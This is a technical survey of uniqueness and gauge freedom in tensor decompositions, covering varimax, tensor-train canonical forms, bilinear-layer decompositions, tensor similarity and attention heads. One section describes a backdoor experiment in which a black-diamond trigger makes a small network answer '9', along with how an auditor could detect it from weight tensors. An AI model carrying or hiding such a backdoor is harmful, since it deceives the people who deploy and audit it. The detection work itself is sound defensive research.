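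Uniqueness doesn't prove that a core has special structure either. If all six optional entries in the family of Kiers and colleagues are free, the core has nine nonzero entries. The three matrices add 27 parameters, but nine of these only rescale the factors. The theorem leaves no other continuous freedom, so the set of resulting tensors has dimension 9 + 27 − 9 = 27, the same as the space of all 3×3×3 tensors. A sizeable share of these tensors therefore have a core of this form and unique factors, but no special structure.

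### Why varimax can recover real factors

Varimax always returns a rotation, even when the data give no reason to choose one over another. In 1956 Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed that if the factors are Gaussian, every rotation fits the data equally well. The statistician Cosma Shalizi therefore questioned how the factors can be interpreted.

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, answer that real factors are often not Gaussian. Their argument uses kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean divided by the square of its variance. Suppose we mix two independent factors with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ in the proportions cos t and sin t. The average fourth power of the mixture is

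3 + (κ − 3)(cos⁴t + sin⁴t).

If κ is greater than 3, this is largest when t is 0° or 90°, so maximising fourth powers separates the factors. If κ is 3, as it is for a Gaussian variable, every angle gives the same value. If κ is less than 3, the maximum is at 45°, where the factors are mixed equally.

Sparse factors usually have high kurtosis. A factor that is 1 or −1, equally often, in 10% of cases and zero otherwise has a kurtosis κ of 10. Rohe and Zeng prove that κ is greater than 3 whenever a factor is zero with probability above 5/6. So when Thurstone looked for sparse factors, he was also checking the condition that varimax needs. In a dataset of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, plots of the principal components showed streaks radiating from the origin, and varimax aligned them with the axes.

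Their model for the expected data is ZBYᵀ, where B serves as a core and need not be diagonal. If the entries of both Z and Y are independent with κ greater than 3, varimax can recover both sets of factors. Spearman's problem is therefore solvable without a third mode, but only under these statistical assumptions. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) raises the question of how well the method works if κ approaches 3 or the number of factors grows.

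To apply this argument to a layer's weights, we would treat each input coordinate as an observation and each feature's weight on it as a value. This might make sense for pixels, if each feature depends on a small part of the image. In the middle of a language model, the coordinates may be arbitrary, so we have less reason to expect the weights to be sparse in them. We could instead look for features that are rarely active, as sparse autoencoders do, but that requires data.

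### Zeros that determine a rotation

Independence is a strong assumption. Share returns, for example, can violate it by all becoming more volatile at the same time. In *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, Mesters and Zwiernik (2022) replace independence with conditions on cumulant tensors. For variables with mean zero, the third-order cumulant tensor holds the average product of every three variables, and higher-order cumulants also subtract what follows from lower orders. Independent variables have diagonal cumulant tensors. Mesters and Zwiernik proved that a single diagonal tensor of order three or higher is generally enough to fix the rotation, up to the order and signs of the variables. A tensor that is nonzero only where every index appears an even number of times is also generally enough, and this condition allows for shared volatility. Neither condition fixes the rotation for Gaussian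 variables, because all their cumulants above order two are zero.

They conjectured that fewer zeros would suffice, and Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) proved it in *Orthogonal eigenvectors and singular vectors of tensors*. An eigenvector of a symmetric tensor is a unit vector v for which inserting v into all modes but one gives a multiple of v. For a cubic polynomial, the coordinate vectors are all eigenvectors if and only if no term has the form zᵢzⱼ² with i ≠ j, as in z₁³ + 2z₂³ + 3z₃³ + z₁z₂z₃. The theorem is that a generic symmetric tensor with an orthogonal basis of eigenvectors has only one such basis, up to signs.

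Most cubic polynomials have no orthogonal basis of eigenvectors. A cubic polynomial in ten variables has 220 coefficients, and a rotation to such a basis must make 90 of them zero, but a rotation has only 45 parameters. By contrast, every symmetric matrix has an orthogonal basis of eigenvectors, so this property doesn't distinguish between symmetric matrices.

Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, show that the same zeros characterise variables that are pairwise mean independent, meaning that knowing one never changes the expected value of another. Dropping even one of these zero conditions generally makes the rotation ambiguous. They also show that the rotation is unique at order three if at most one diagonal entry is zero, and at order four if all the diagonal entries are distinct.

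For tensors without symmetry, Ribot and colleagues similarly prove that a generic tensor with an orthogonal basis of singular vectors has only one such basis, up to sign, except in the 2×2×2×2 format, where it has four. Written in this basis, a 3×3×3 tensor has zeros in the same 18 positions where Kiers and colleagues imposed them. Rotations have only nine parameters here, so a tensor that reaches this pattern by rotation has special structure, whereas reaching it with general invertible matrices is no evidence of structure.

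Allowing only rotations makes sense for random variables because we can transform the observed variables to be uncorrelated with variance 1. If the sources are also uncorrelated, only a rotation remains unknown. A layer's weights alone don't provide a covariance, so we need another justification for the layer's inner product. The theorem for symmetric tensors could apply to a layer of cubic neurons with one output, but neither theorem automatically covers bilinear layers, whose tensors are symmetric in only two modes.

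*Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (Saha, Barbarino and Gillis, 2025) proves that the decomposition can also be unique when the factor matrices are nonnegative and sparse enough. They are sparse enough if, for example, every component has a row where only it is nonzero. The core may have negative entries, but certain slices or unfoldings must have full column rank, and the method chooses the solution that minimises their volume. Network weights usually have both signs, so this result would apply only if training constrained them.

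*When are Overcomplete Topic Models Identifiable?* (2013) obtains unique Tucker decompositions with more components than dimensions by requiring particular zeros and symmetries in the core. Its components are topics in documents, and the zeros follow from assuming that a topic persists over several consecutive words. We would need a comparable reason to expect the required pattern in a trained layer.

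### Testing whether the simplicity is real

These theorems answer the objection that a simplicity criterion creates the structure it finds, but only when their assumptions hold. Real weights will contain small entries instead of exact zeros, and a flexible pattern can fit almost any tensor. Ribot and colleagues fitted their pattern to the fourth-order cumulants of 25 share portfolios and found a relative error of 0.036, compared with 0.36 for a diagonal core. But their pattern sets only 2,400 of the tensor's 390,625 entries to zero. A tensor with random entries of equal variance would have a relative error of at most about 0.08 even before rotation, so much of the improvement over the diagonal core comes from requiring far fewer zeros.

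A trained layer needs the same comparison. One could generate random tensors with the same dimensions, symmetry and singular values as the layer's tensor, rotate them with the same criterion, and count the core entries below a fixed threshold. If the trained layer's core has many more small entries than the random cores, its simplicity comes from the weights. One should also repeat the search from different starting points, because several rotations may give almost equally simple cores with different features.

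## Gauge freedom and canonical forms of tensor trains

A Tucker decomposition allows one change of basis per mode, and a tensor train allows one per bond. For fixed i, j and k, the local tensors of a three-mode train supply a row vector A(i), a matrix B(j) and a column vector C(k), and

T(i,j,k) = A(i) B(j) C(k).

Inserting GG⁻¹ on the first bond and HH⁻¹ on the second, for any invertible matrices G and H, gives

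T(i,j,k) = [A(i)G] [G⁻¹B(j)H] [H⁻¹C(k)].

The brackets hold the new local tensors. For a closed chain, whose last tensor connects back to its first, *Introduction to matrix-product states and tensor networks* (2026) counts Ndχ² parameters, where N is the number of tensors, d the number of values of each open index and χ the bond dimension. The changes of basis make Nχ² − 1 of these parameters redundant, which is about half when d = 2.

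Some developers exploit this redundancy to hide information about a model's training data. Valverde and colleagues describe how randomly changing a trained model's gauge can do this without affecting its outputs. A pattern in a chain's raw tensors may therefore reflect only the gauge in which training ended.

### Building the canonical forms

In the left-canonical form, stacking the matrices B(1), B(2), … of a local tensor on top of one another gives a tall matrix with orthonormal columns. *The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states* (2010) shows how to get there with QR decompositions, which factor a matrix into a part Q with orthonormal columns and an upper triangular part R:

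1. Factor the first tensor as A = QR. Keep Q as the new first tensor and multiply R into the next one.
2. Stack the matrices RB(j), factor the result in the same way, keep the new Q and pass the new R along.
3. Continue until the last tensor, which absorbs the final R.

Working from the other end gives the right-canonical form, in which the matrices of each tensor, placed side by side, form a single matrix with orthonormal rows. The mixed-canonical form uses left-canonical tensors up to some bond and right-canonical tensors after it, with a matrix S on that bond.

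The mixed form lets us compute the singular value decomposition of a large unfolding from that of the small matrix S. The unfolding of T at the bond is the matrix we get by grouping the indices of T into those before the bond and those after it. The tensors on the left multiply to a block with orthonormal columns and those on the right to a block with orthonormal rows, so a singular value decomposition of S gives one for the whole unfolding. In a chain of 20 ten-valued indices, the middle unfolding has 10¹⁰ rows, while the number of rows in S is only the bond dimension.

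QR decompositions alone do not fix the gauge, because inserting an orthogonal matrix and its transpose on a bond preserves the left-canonical condition. A return sweep with singular value decompositions removes most of this remaining freedom.

### One sweep in numbers

The example used for Jennrich's argument has the terms a₁⊗b₁⊗c₁ and a₂⊗b₂⊗c₂, with a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (1, 1), b₁ = (1, 0), b₂ = (0, 1), c₁ = (1, 1) and c₂ = (2, 1). Any CP decomposition is already a tensor train with diagonal matrices in the middle. Here the train is

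A = (1 1; 0 1), B(1) = (1 0; 0 0), B(2) = (0 0; 0 1), C = (1 1; 2 1).

We first sweep from left to right. A is upper triangular, so its QR decomposition has Q = I and R = A. Q becomes the first tensor, and multiplying R into the middle matrices gives (1 0; 0 0) and (0 1; 0 1). Stacked, these have the columns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 1.41. Dividing each column by its length makes the middle tensor left-canonical, and multiplying the rows of C by the same lengths gives (1 1; 2.83 1.41).

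The way back starts from this last matrix, which has singular values 3.44 and 0.41. Its right singular vectors, (0.87, 0.49) and (−0.49, 0.87), become the last tensor. Multiplying the remaining factors into the middle matrices gives (1.36 0.38; 0 0) and (2.23 −0.12; 2.23 −0.12). Placed side by side, these form a matrix with singular values 3.33 and 0.95 and left singular vectors (0.77, 0.63) and (−0.63, 0.77).

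The middle matrices are no longer diagonal, and the original vectors no longer appear. In the first mode, the singular vectors lie at 39° and 129° to a₁, whereas a₂ lies at 45° to a₁. The squared singular values at each bond add up to 12, the sum of the squared entries of T.

We can also use the singular values to decide what to discard. Dropping the singular value 0.41 reduces the second bond to one dimension and changes the tensor by 12% of its size. When we reduce the dimensions of several bonds, the squared error is at most twice the sum of the squared singular values we drop.

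Vidal (2003), in *Efficient classical simulation of slightly entangled quantum computations*, introduced a form that displays the singular values on every bond at once:

T(i,j,k) = Γ₁(i) Λ₁ Γ₂(j) Λ₂ Γ₃(k).

In the example, Λ₁ is the diagonal matrix with entries 3.33 and 0.95, and Λ₂ has entries 3.44 and 0.41. Multiplying each Γ by the Λ on its left gives left-canonical tensors, and multiplying by the Λ on its right gives right-canonical ones. Vidal used the form to simulate quantum computers with little entanglement. For 50 qubits and bonds of dimension 10, the form describes the state with about 10,500 numbers instead of 10¹⁵, and an operation on two neighbouring qubits changes only their Γ's and the Λ between them.

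### What the tensor determines

The numbers in Λ are the singular values of an unfolding of T, so they don't depend on which chain we started from. Neither does the rank of each unfolding, which is the smallest possible dimension of its bond. *The Tensor Networks Anthology* (2017) notes that the canonical form reaches this minimum on every bond at once.

If the singular values at a bond all differ, T also determines the singular vectors, except that we can flip the signs of a left vector and its right partner together, or multiply the two by opposite phases if they are complex. If some singular values are equal, T determines their vectors only up to a rotation, as in the higher-order singular value decomposition.

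The choice of sign in the local tensors can affect the output of a program that reads them. *Tensor network structured neural networks* tested this with models trained on three physics problems. Reversing the sign of one coordinate on the middle bond left the input tensor unchanged but changed the models' predictions by 13% to 49% on average.

To prevent this, the paper uses a rule that gives identical local tensors for any two trains of the same tensor, even when singular values are equal. At each bond, the rule projects the coordinate vectors onto the relevant subspace in a fixed order and orthonormalizes the results. The resulting basis is unique, but it depends on the order chosen for the coordinates.

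Models trained to predict the ground state of a chain of 16 spins had a test error of 15% when they used tensors directly from singular value decompositions. The fixed rule made the basis consistent and reduced the error to 0.8%. Tensors written by hand in a basis that reflected the structure of the problem, with each physical quantity in a known position, reduced it to 0.007%.

### When two singular values are equal

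The tensor e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂⊗e₂ shows how canonical forms differ from CP decompositions. At the first bond, its unfolding has the rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), so both singular values are 1. The same holds at the second bond. For any angle t, let u₁ = (cos t, sin t) and u₂ = (−sin t, cos t). Then the tensor equals

u₁⊗(cos t · e₁⊗e₁ + sin t · e₂⊗e₂) + u₂⊗(−sin t · e₁⊗e₁ + cos t · e₂⊗e₂).

The two matrices in brackets are perpendicular and have length 1 for every t, so each choice gives a valid singular value decomposition at this bond. At 45°, for example, the directions on the first mode are the normalised sum and difference of e₁ and e₂. We can choose the angle at the second bond independently.

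The CP decomposition has no such freedom. All three Kruskal ranks are 2, so Kruskal's theorem guarantees that e₁ and e₂ are the only possible directions in each mode. The rotated sum is not a CP decomposition unless t is a multiple of 90°, because otherwise both matrices in brackets have rank two, and a CP term requires rank one. A singular value decomposition does not distinguish rank-one from rank-two matrices here, because it treats everything to the right of the bond as one long vector.

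Making the singular values slightly different removes the ambiguity but leaves the singular vectors as unstable as eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues. Take

1.01·e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂⊗e₂,

whose singular vectors in the first mode are e₁ and e₂. Adding 0.01(e₂⊗e₁⊗e₁ + e₁⊗e₂⊗e₂) changes the tensor by only 0.014, yet it turns these singular vectors by 32°. The new tensor is

(1.01e₁ + 0.01e₂)⊗e₁⊗e₁ + (0.01e₁ + e₂)⊗e₂⊗e₂,

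so the CP vectors turn by less than 0.6°. The condition number of the original CP decomposition is 1, the best possible.

A canonical form reliably identifies a sequence of subspaces ordered by weight. If there is a clear gap between the k-th singular value and the next, the top k singular vectors span a stable subspace. The singular vectors must be perpendicular to each other, so they generally differ from the CP vectors, as in the numerical sweep. The first bond also has no more singular vectors than the first mode has dimensions, so these vectors cannot form an overcomplete set of directions.

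These subspaces and their order depend on the choice of inner product, just as the eigenvectors of an interaction matrix do. For example, measuring one input coordinate in smaller units can change which direction has the largest singular value.

### The fundamental theorem

Every gauge transformation preserves the tensor. Conversely, by a fundamental theorem, two sets of local tensors that give the same tensor differ only by a gauge transformation.

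In an open chain with the smallest possible bonds, multiplying the tensors to the left of any bond gives a block whose columns form a basis of the unfolding's column space. Two such chains for the same tensor give two bases of the same space, so exactly one invertible matrix G turns one block into the other. Comparing the blocks at neighbouring bonds shows that these matrices also relate the local tensors. The argument fails if a bond is larger than necessary, because an unused coordinate can hold arbitrary numbers on one side of the bond if the other side has zeros there.

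Physicists usually state the theorem for uniform closed chains, also called uniform matrix product states, which repeat the same D×D matrices M(1), …, M(d) at every position:

T(i₁,…,iₙ) = trace of M(i₁)M(i₂)…M(iₙ).

Suppose that matrices N(i) give the same tensors as M(i) for all sufficiently large n. If both sets are injective, then N(i) = GM(i)G⁻¹ for some invertible G, up to a phase. A set is injective if its matrices span the space of all D×D matrices, so the open index must have at least D² values. Normality is a weaker condition, which requires only that the products of L consecutive matrices span this space for some L. For normal chains whose tensors may differ from place to place, *Symmetries and local transformations of translationally invariant Matrix Product States* (2021) states a version of this result that requires the two chains to give the same tensor at only one length,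 which must be at least 2L + 1.

The tensor e₁⊗e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂⊗e₂ shows why some condition is necessary. Acuaviva, Makam and colleagues (2022), in *The minimal canonical form of a tensor network*, compare two ways to generate it and its longer versions:

M(1) = (1 1; 0 0), M(2) = (0 1; 0 1)

N(1) = (1 0; 0 0), N(2) = (0 0; 0 1)

The two pairs give the same tensor at every length, because the upper right entries of M never affect the trace. But N(1) and N(2) commute, while M(1) and M(2) do not, so no G can turn one pair into the other. With G = (ε 0; 0 1), the transformed matrices GM(i)G⁻¹ are (1 ε; 0 0) and (0 ε; 0 1). These approach N(1) and N(2) as ε goes to zero but never equal them.

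Acuaviva and colleagues therefore count two sets of matrices as equivalent if gauge transformations can bring them arbitrarily close to a common limit. With this definition, the theorem holds without conditions. Two uniform chains are equivalent exactly when they give the same tensors at all lengths, and checking lengths up to D² is enough.

### Networks with loops

Removing a bond from an open chain or a tree divides the network in two, which gives an unfolding of T and hence a singular value decomposition. In a closed chain, the tensors on either side of a removed bond are still connected through the rest of the chain, so a single bond has no unfolding. Cutting two bonds divides the chain, but the resulting singular values describe the two bonds jointly. In the uniform chain above, each bond has dimension 2, so the indices of the two cut bonds have four joint values. The unfolding has only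 rank two and does not determine how to split those two dimensions between the bonds.

Evenbly (2018), in *Gauge fixing, canonical forms and optimal truncations in tensor networks*, starts from a bond's environment, computed by joining the network to a copy of itself and leaving that bond out of both. If removing the bond splits the network in two, the environment is a product of one part for each side, as LMU Munich's *2D Canonical Forms, Isometric PEPS* explains, and a singular value decomposition is enough to fix the gauge. The environment of a bond in a loop generally does not factor this way. Evenbly proposes a gauge that also works for loops, a measure of the correlations that run around the loop, and a way to remove those correlations before truncating a bond.

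The minimal canonical form of Acuaviva and colleagues follows a different principle. Among all equivalent local tensors, including limits, it uses those with the smallest sum of squared entries. In the example, this sum is 4 for M, 2 + 2ε² for the transformed matrices and 2 for N, so N is minimal. At a minimum, no small gauge transformation can change the sum to first order. For a uniform closed chain with real matrices, this gives the condition

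Σᵢ M(i)M(i)ᵀ = Σᵢ M(i)ᵀM(i),

and a theorem from geometric invariant theory guarantees that any matrices satisfying it are minimal. *Tensor Network Methods for Extracting CFT Data from Fixed-Point Tensors* (2023) turns the condition into an algorithm, repeatedly changing the gauge to make the tensor smaller.

The minimal form is unique only up to rotations, or unitary matrices in the complex case. Diagonalising the matrix on either side of the condition would select a basis if its eigenvalues differed. For N, however, this matrix is the identity, so the equal-weight problem returns. For open chains, applying the same idea to the blocks on either side of each bond gives Vidal's form, with the square root of each Λ absorbed into both neighbouring tensors.

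The principle also extends to grids, but their many loops cause a more serious difficulty. *Normal projected entangled pair states generating the same state* (2018) points out that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of local tensors, whether they generate the same tensors on square grids of all sizes. This problem doesn't arise for normal tensors, because two that generate the same tensors can differ only by a gauge. Acuaviva and colleagues cover all tensors by using a stricter condition. Two local tensors have the same minimal form exactly when they generate the same tensor on every network, however irregular, that joins left legs to right legs and top legs to bottom legs, and an algorithm can decide whether they do.

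*Tensor network manifolds and Riemannian fundamental theorem for tensor networks* (Páez Velasco, 2026) shows that, for matrix product states and several other families, dividing out the gauge freedom gives a smooth curved space with one point for each tensor. Optimisation methods can then work without redundant directions.

Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Bond Gauge*, finds that some networks with loops have further freedom that does not come from individual bonds. The networks represent weighted graph states, whose entries are products of one factor for each pair of neighbouring vertices. Changing the local tensor at a vertex can multiply T by any function of the indices at that vertex and its neighbours. In a square with opposite corners a and b, the other two corners, c and d, are neighbours of both, so we can multiply T by a function f(x_c, x_d) through the tensor at a and divide by it through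 the tensor at b. T stays the same, but if f depends on x_c and x_d jointly, no combination of gauge transformations on single bonds changes the local tensors in this way.

On the periodic lattices that Cheng analyses, all first-order freedom beyond the bond gauges comes from triangles, squares without diagonals, and pairs of triangles that share an edge. But weighted graph states are a special case. Cheng proves that, under some conditions on size and bond dimension, generic tensors allow only bond gauges to first order in all 39 families of networks studied.

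## Canonical forms and basis-free comparison of stacked bilinear layers

Canonical forms work for chains because removing any bond splits the chain in two. In a stack of bilinear layers, each layer multiplies pairs of entries of its input vector, so it uses that vector twice, and the connection between two layers is not a single bond. Dooms and colleagues get around this by giving each use of the vector its own copy of the layers that produce it. In a three-layer stack, the third layer takes its two inputs from two copies of the second layer. These need four copies of the first layer, which need eight copies of the embedding, the linear map from the input x to the first bond. The result is a tree whose leaves all receive the same x.

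When changing basis, we can choose only one invertible matrix for each bond of the original network, and all copies of that bond in the tree must share it. For example, the bond between the first and second layers appears four times in the tree. Using a different matrix on each copy would preserve the tree's tensor, but the four copies of the first layer would then differ, and we could no longer fold the tree back into a network.

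Dooms and colleagues append a constant 1 to the input, so a three-layer stack can compute terms of every degree up to eight instead of only degree eight.

### Orthogonalise, diagonalise, truncate

Their algorithm, ODT, chooses a basis for every bond. It starts from the third-order tensor of each layer, called its core, after symmetrising the two inputs. It then has three steps:

1. Orthogonalise. Starting from the embedding, flatten each core into a matrix with one row per output and factor it as RQ, where Q has orthonormal rows. Keep Q as the new core and multiply R into both inputs of the next core. The final linear map U, which produces the class scores, absorbs the last R.
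2. Diagonalise. Working back from the class scores, compute a Gram matrix for each bond and find its eigenvectors.
3. Truncate. On each bond, keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and multiply them into the cores on both sides.

To define the Gram matrix of a bond, join the tree to a second copy of itself at every index, then cut one copy of the bond in both. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix are the singular vectors of the tree's unfolding at that bond, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Computing the matrix this way would involve the whole tree, but the orthonormal cores cancel in pairs. The first Gram matrix is UᵀU, and the others follow from

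Mᵢ(a,b) = Σ Qᵢ(p,a,c) Mᵢ₊₁(p,q) Qᵢ(q,b,c), summed over p, q and c.

All copies of a bond have the same surroundings, so one Gram matrix per bond of the original network is enough.

For example, let the first layer compute h₁ = x₁² and h₂ = 0.1x₂², and let the second compute h₁² + h₂². Orthogonalising the first core gives R = (1 0; 0 0.1) and leaves the features z₁ = x₁² and z₂ = x₂². R multiplies both inputs of the second core, so the output becomes z₁² + 0.01z₂². The Gram matrix is (1 0; 0 0.0001), so the singular values are 1 and 0.01, and dropping z₂ changes the tensor by 1% of its size. A separate singular value decomposition of the original second core would give two equal singular values, and so no reason to drop either feature.

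The running time grows linearly with depth and as the fourth power of the width. Memory is the tighter limit, because the number of entries in a full core is the cube of the width, which is 17 million at a width of 256 and 69 billion at 4,096.

### The error bound

With L layers, the tree has 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 bonds. If the squared singular values dropped at each bond sum to at most a fraction ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) of the total, the truncated tensor differs from the original by at most ε times the original's size. For three layers and an error of 10%, the squared singular values dropped at each bond can sum to at most 0.067% of the total.

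Dooms and colleagues write the condition with the Frobenius norms of the Gram matrices, which sum the fourth powers of the singular values. The proof they follow, in *Learning with tree-based tensor formats* (Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil, 2018), requires the sum of squares. The difference matters when many singular values are small. If one singular value is 1 and a hundred are 0.1, the small ones account for half of the sum of squares but only 1% of the sum of fourth powers.

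A small error in the tensor also does not guarantee a small error in the outputs. Grelier and colleagues consider functions whose leaves receive independent random variables, and they scale the basis so that the tensor's norm equals the function's root-mean-square value. In a stacked network, every leaf receives the same x, so this equality no longer holds. This leaves a worst-case bound on the output error, equal to the tensor error times the eighth power of the input's length. For an input of length 10, that factor is 100 million. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

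### A three-layer digit classifier

They tested the algorithm on SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers. Their network had three bilinear layers with 256-dimensional bonds and reached 85.4% test accuracy. A ReLU network of the same depth reached 87.3%, and a linear model only 23%. At depths from one to four layers, the ReLU networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate, so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the result by describing the accuracies as equal.

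ODT removed about 70% of the bond dimensions without lowering accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. The effective dimension of a bond, which gives little weight to directions with small singular values, was far lower than in separate decompositions of the layers:

| Bond | Separate decompositions | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
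| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The first two layers were sparse and almost linear. Products with the constant input made up about 90% of the norm of their interaction matrices, and multiplying a feature by a constant is linear. Most of the quadratic computation therefore happens in the third layer, whose core is denser. The accuracies are consistent with this, since a network with a single bilinear layer already reached 83.8%. The constant also stayed in its own dimension, although nothing in the algorithm keeps it separate from the other inputs.

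Near-linearity also made the features easier to view. Dooms and colleagues took the top eigenvector of the third layer for each digit, traced it back through the linear parts of the earlier layers, and produced images that resembled typical digits. For the digit 5, the negative eigenvectors responded to a stroke that closes the top and turns the 5 into a 9. This shortcut would not work for a network whose early layers compute important products.

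### What the algorithm makes canonical

ODT gives the same result whichever gauge training ended in. As in a chain, the new basis is unique up to signs if the singular values at each bond are distinct.

The basis also depends on the inner products chosen for the inputs and outputs. Starting from UᵀU treats the ten class scores as perpendicular directions of equal importance, so adding the same polynomial to every score could change every Gram matrix, just as it can change the eigenvectors of a single layer. On the input side, if we double all the pixel values and adjust the weights to compensate, each degree-k coefficient shrinks by a factor of 2ᵏ, so low-degree terms count for relatively more. The 90% share of the constant input therefore partly reflects how the pixels were scaled.

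The features on each bond must also be orthogonal, so they cannot be overcomplete. Forcing overlapping features into an orthogonal basis can make their interactions look denser than they are.

Even with all these choices fixed, the form is canonical for the tree, not for the function. One network could compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another could compute x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ and multiply those. Both networks output x₁x₂x₃x₄, but the features on their bonds span different spaces, so no change of basis on the bond turns one network into the other. Symmetrising each core doesn't help, because it never exchanges inputs in different branches of the tree.

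ODT ranks directions by their weight in the tensor, regardless of how often the data activate them. A direction that matters for every photograph can therefore rank below one that responds only to unrealistic images. This ranking is useful for finding rare or hidden mechanisms, but less useful for explaining typical predictions. Dooms and colleagues mention including the dataset in the decomposition as ongoing work.

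### Comparing networks without choosing a basis

Some questions about a network don't require a basis at all. To find out whether two networks compute the same thing, we can compare quantities that no change of gauge affects. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do this with tensor similarity, which extends cosine similarity from vectors to tensors:

sim(A,B) = ⟨A,B⟩ / (‖A‖‖B‖).

It ranges from −1 to 1. For single layers with symmetrised tensors, it equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

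The inner product can be the ordinary one, which multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prefer one that equals the average product of the two networks' outputs when the inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables. For two layers without biases, each with one output, and interaction matrices Q and Q′, it is

E[(xᵀQx)(xᵀQ′x)] = 2 tr(QQ′) + tr(Q) tr(Q′),

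where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The functions x₁² and x₂² have an ordinary similarity of 0, because their matrices have no nonzero entry in common. Their Gaussian similarity is 1/3, because neither function is ever negative and their outputs therefore agree to some extent.

For stacks, a recursion avoids building the full tensor. Let W, V and D be the matrices of a layer in the first network, and W′, V′ and D′ those of the same layer in the second. Starting with the identity matrix for M, each layer replaces M by

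D[(WMW′ᵀ)⊙(VMV′ᵀ) + (WMV′ᵀ)⊙(VMW′ᵀ)]D′ᵀ.

The trace of the last M gives the ordinary inner product of the two trees, up to a constant that cancels in the similarity. The second product inside the brackets accounts for swapping the two inputs of a layer.

This recursion symmetrises one layer at a time, since symmetrising the whole tensor would destroy its tree structure. A similarity of 1 still implies that the functions are proportional, but stacks that compute proportional functions can have a similarity below 1. For example, the two networks for x₁x₂x₃x₄ have a similarity of 0.

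High similarity doesn't guarantee matching components either. Two tensors of length 1 with an ordinary similarity of 0.99 are 0.14 apart. With a condition number of 10, the rank-one terms could move by as much as 1.4, which is more than the length of the whole tensor.

### Experiments with tensor similarity

In the first experiment, on forgetting, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer SVHN classifier on the digits 0 to 4, then added the remaining digits one at a time. They then continued training on all ten digits as a control, removed the 9s, and finally restored them. Tensor similarity separated the stages with 9s from those without, and the separation was sharper in the tensor slice for the output "9". After the 9s were removed, this slice again resembled its versions from before the network had learned the digit, and was nearly orthogonal to those from stages with 9s. Comparing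 outputs or raw weight matrices gave much weaker signals.

They also trained a second network from a different random start and recorded how its tensor changed when it learned the digit 9. The first network's similarity to this change fell when the 9s disappeared and recovered when they returned. Comparing individual neurons would have been difficult because the networks started with different weights.

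In the second experiment, a single bilinear layer learned to add two numbers modulo 113. It soon fitted the training examples, but its accuracy on other examples jumped only later, a delay known as grokking. The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, corresponding to the initial network, the memorising network and the final solution. They also showed that the network kept changing after the jump, as it settled on the Fourier frequencies it uses for the addition.

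The third experiment was the black-diamond backdoor. One training image in ten carried the diamond, and the network learned to answer "9" to 96% of such images while keeping 81% test accuracy on clean ones. To measure how visible the change was, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity across it:

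| What they compared | Gap in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Full tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensor slices for "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest signal, but collecting them requires knowing the trigger. An auditor who does not know it could still compute all ten slices and notice an unusual change in one. Any further training changes the tensor somewhat, so the audit would need a baseline. In the forgetting experiment, the control stage stayed in the same block as the stage before it, which suggests that ordinary further training has a smaller effect.

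The last experiment used a two-layer, attention-only language model with 2.9 million parameters. To make attention polynomial, the model multiplies two attention patterns entry by entry instead of applying the usual softmax. Across 101 checkpoints, the other measures mainly distinguished the earliest from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several periods separated by sharp transitions. What the model learned at these transitions remains unknown.

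Tensor similarity uses no data, so it can give weight to parameters that never matter in practice. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine distributions. For eight of them, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs. In the ninth, the fourth number was always −10, so it was almost never the second-largest. Many weights then had no effect on the answer but still counted towards tensor similarity, and the correlation fell to 0.61.

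Tensor similarity measures how much a function has changed, and slices can show which outputs changed, but neither describes the input pattern responsible, so tensor similarity cannot identify features. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than attributing them to components. One could use the measure to check a proposed set of features by rebuilding the tensor from them and comparing it with the original. But two different factorisations of the same tensor would both score 1, so this check cannot determine which set of features is right.

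### The same freedom inside attention heads

Attention heads in ordinary transformers have bonds too. A head computes a query, a key and a value for each position in a text, and the inner product of one position's query with another's key determines how much of the other's value it copies. The head's function depends on its query, key, value and output matrices only through the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_Oᵀ. As Zhao and colleagues describe, we can therefore insert an invertible matrix and its inverse in each product without changing the head's function. With 64-dimensional heads, this gives 4,096 free parameters per product.

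*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that the only ambiguity in a multi-head attention layer comes from this freedom and the order of the heads. The theorem requires all the matrices to have full rank and no two heads to share the same W_QW_Kᵀ. The paper then shows how rotary position encoding, common in current language models, reduces the freedom. The encoding inserts a rotation R(s) between W_Q and W_Kᵀ that depends on the distance s between two positions. A change of basis must commute with these rotations, which leaves one scaling and one rotation for each pair of coordinates, or 64 parameters instead of 4,096. The freedom in W_VW_Oᵀ is unaffected. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that query heads that share a key head must all use the same rescaling, much like the copies of a core in a tree.

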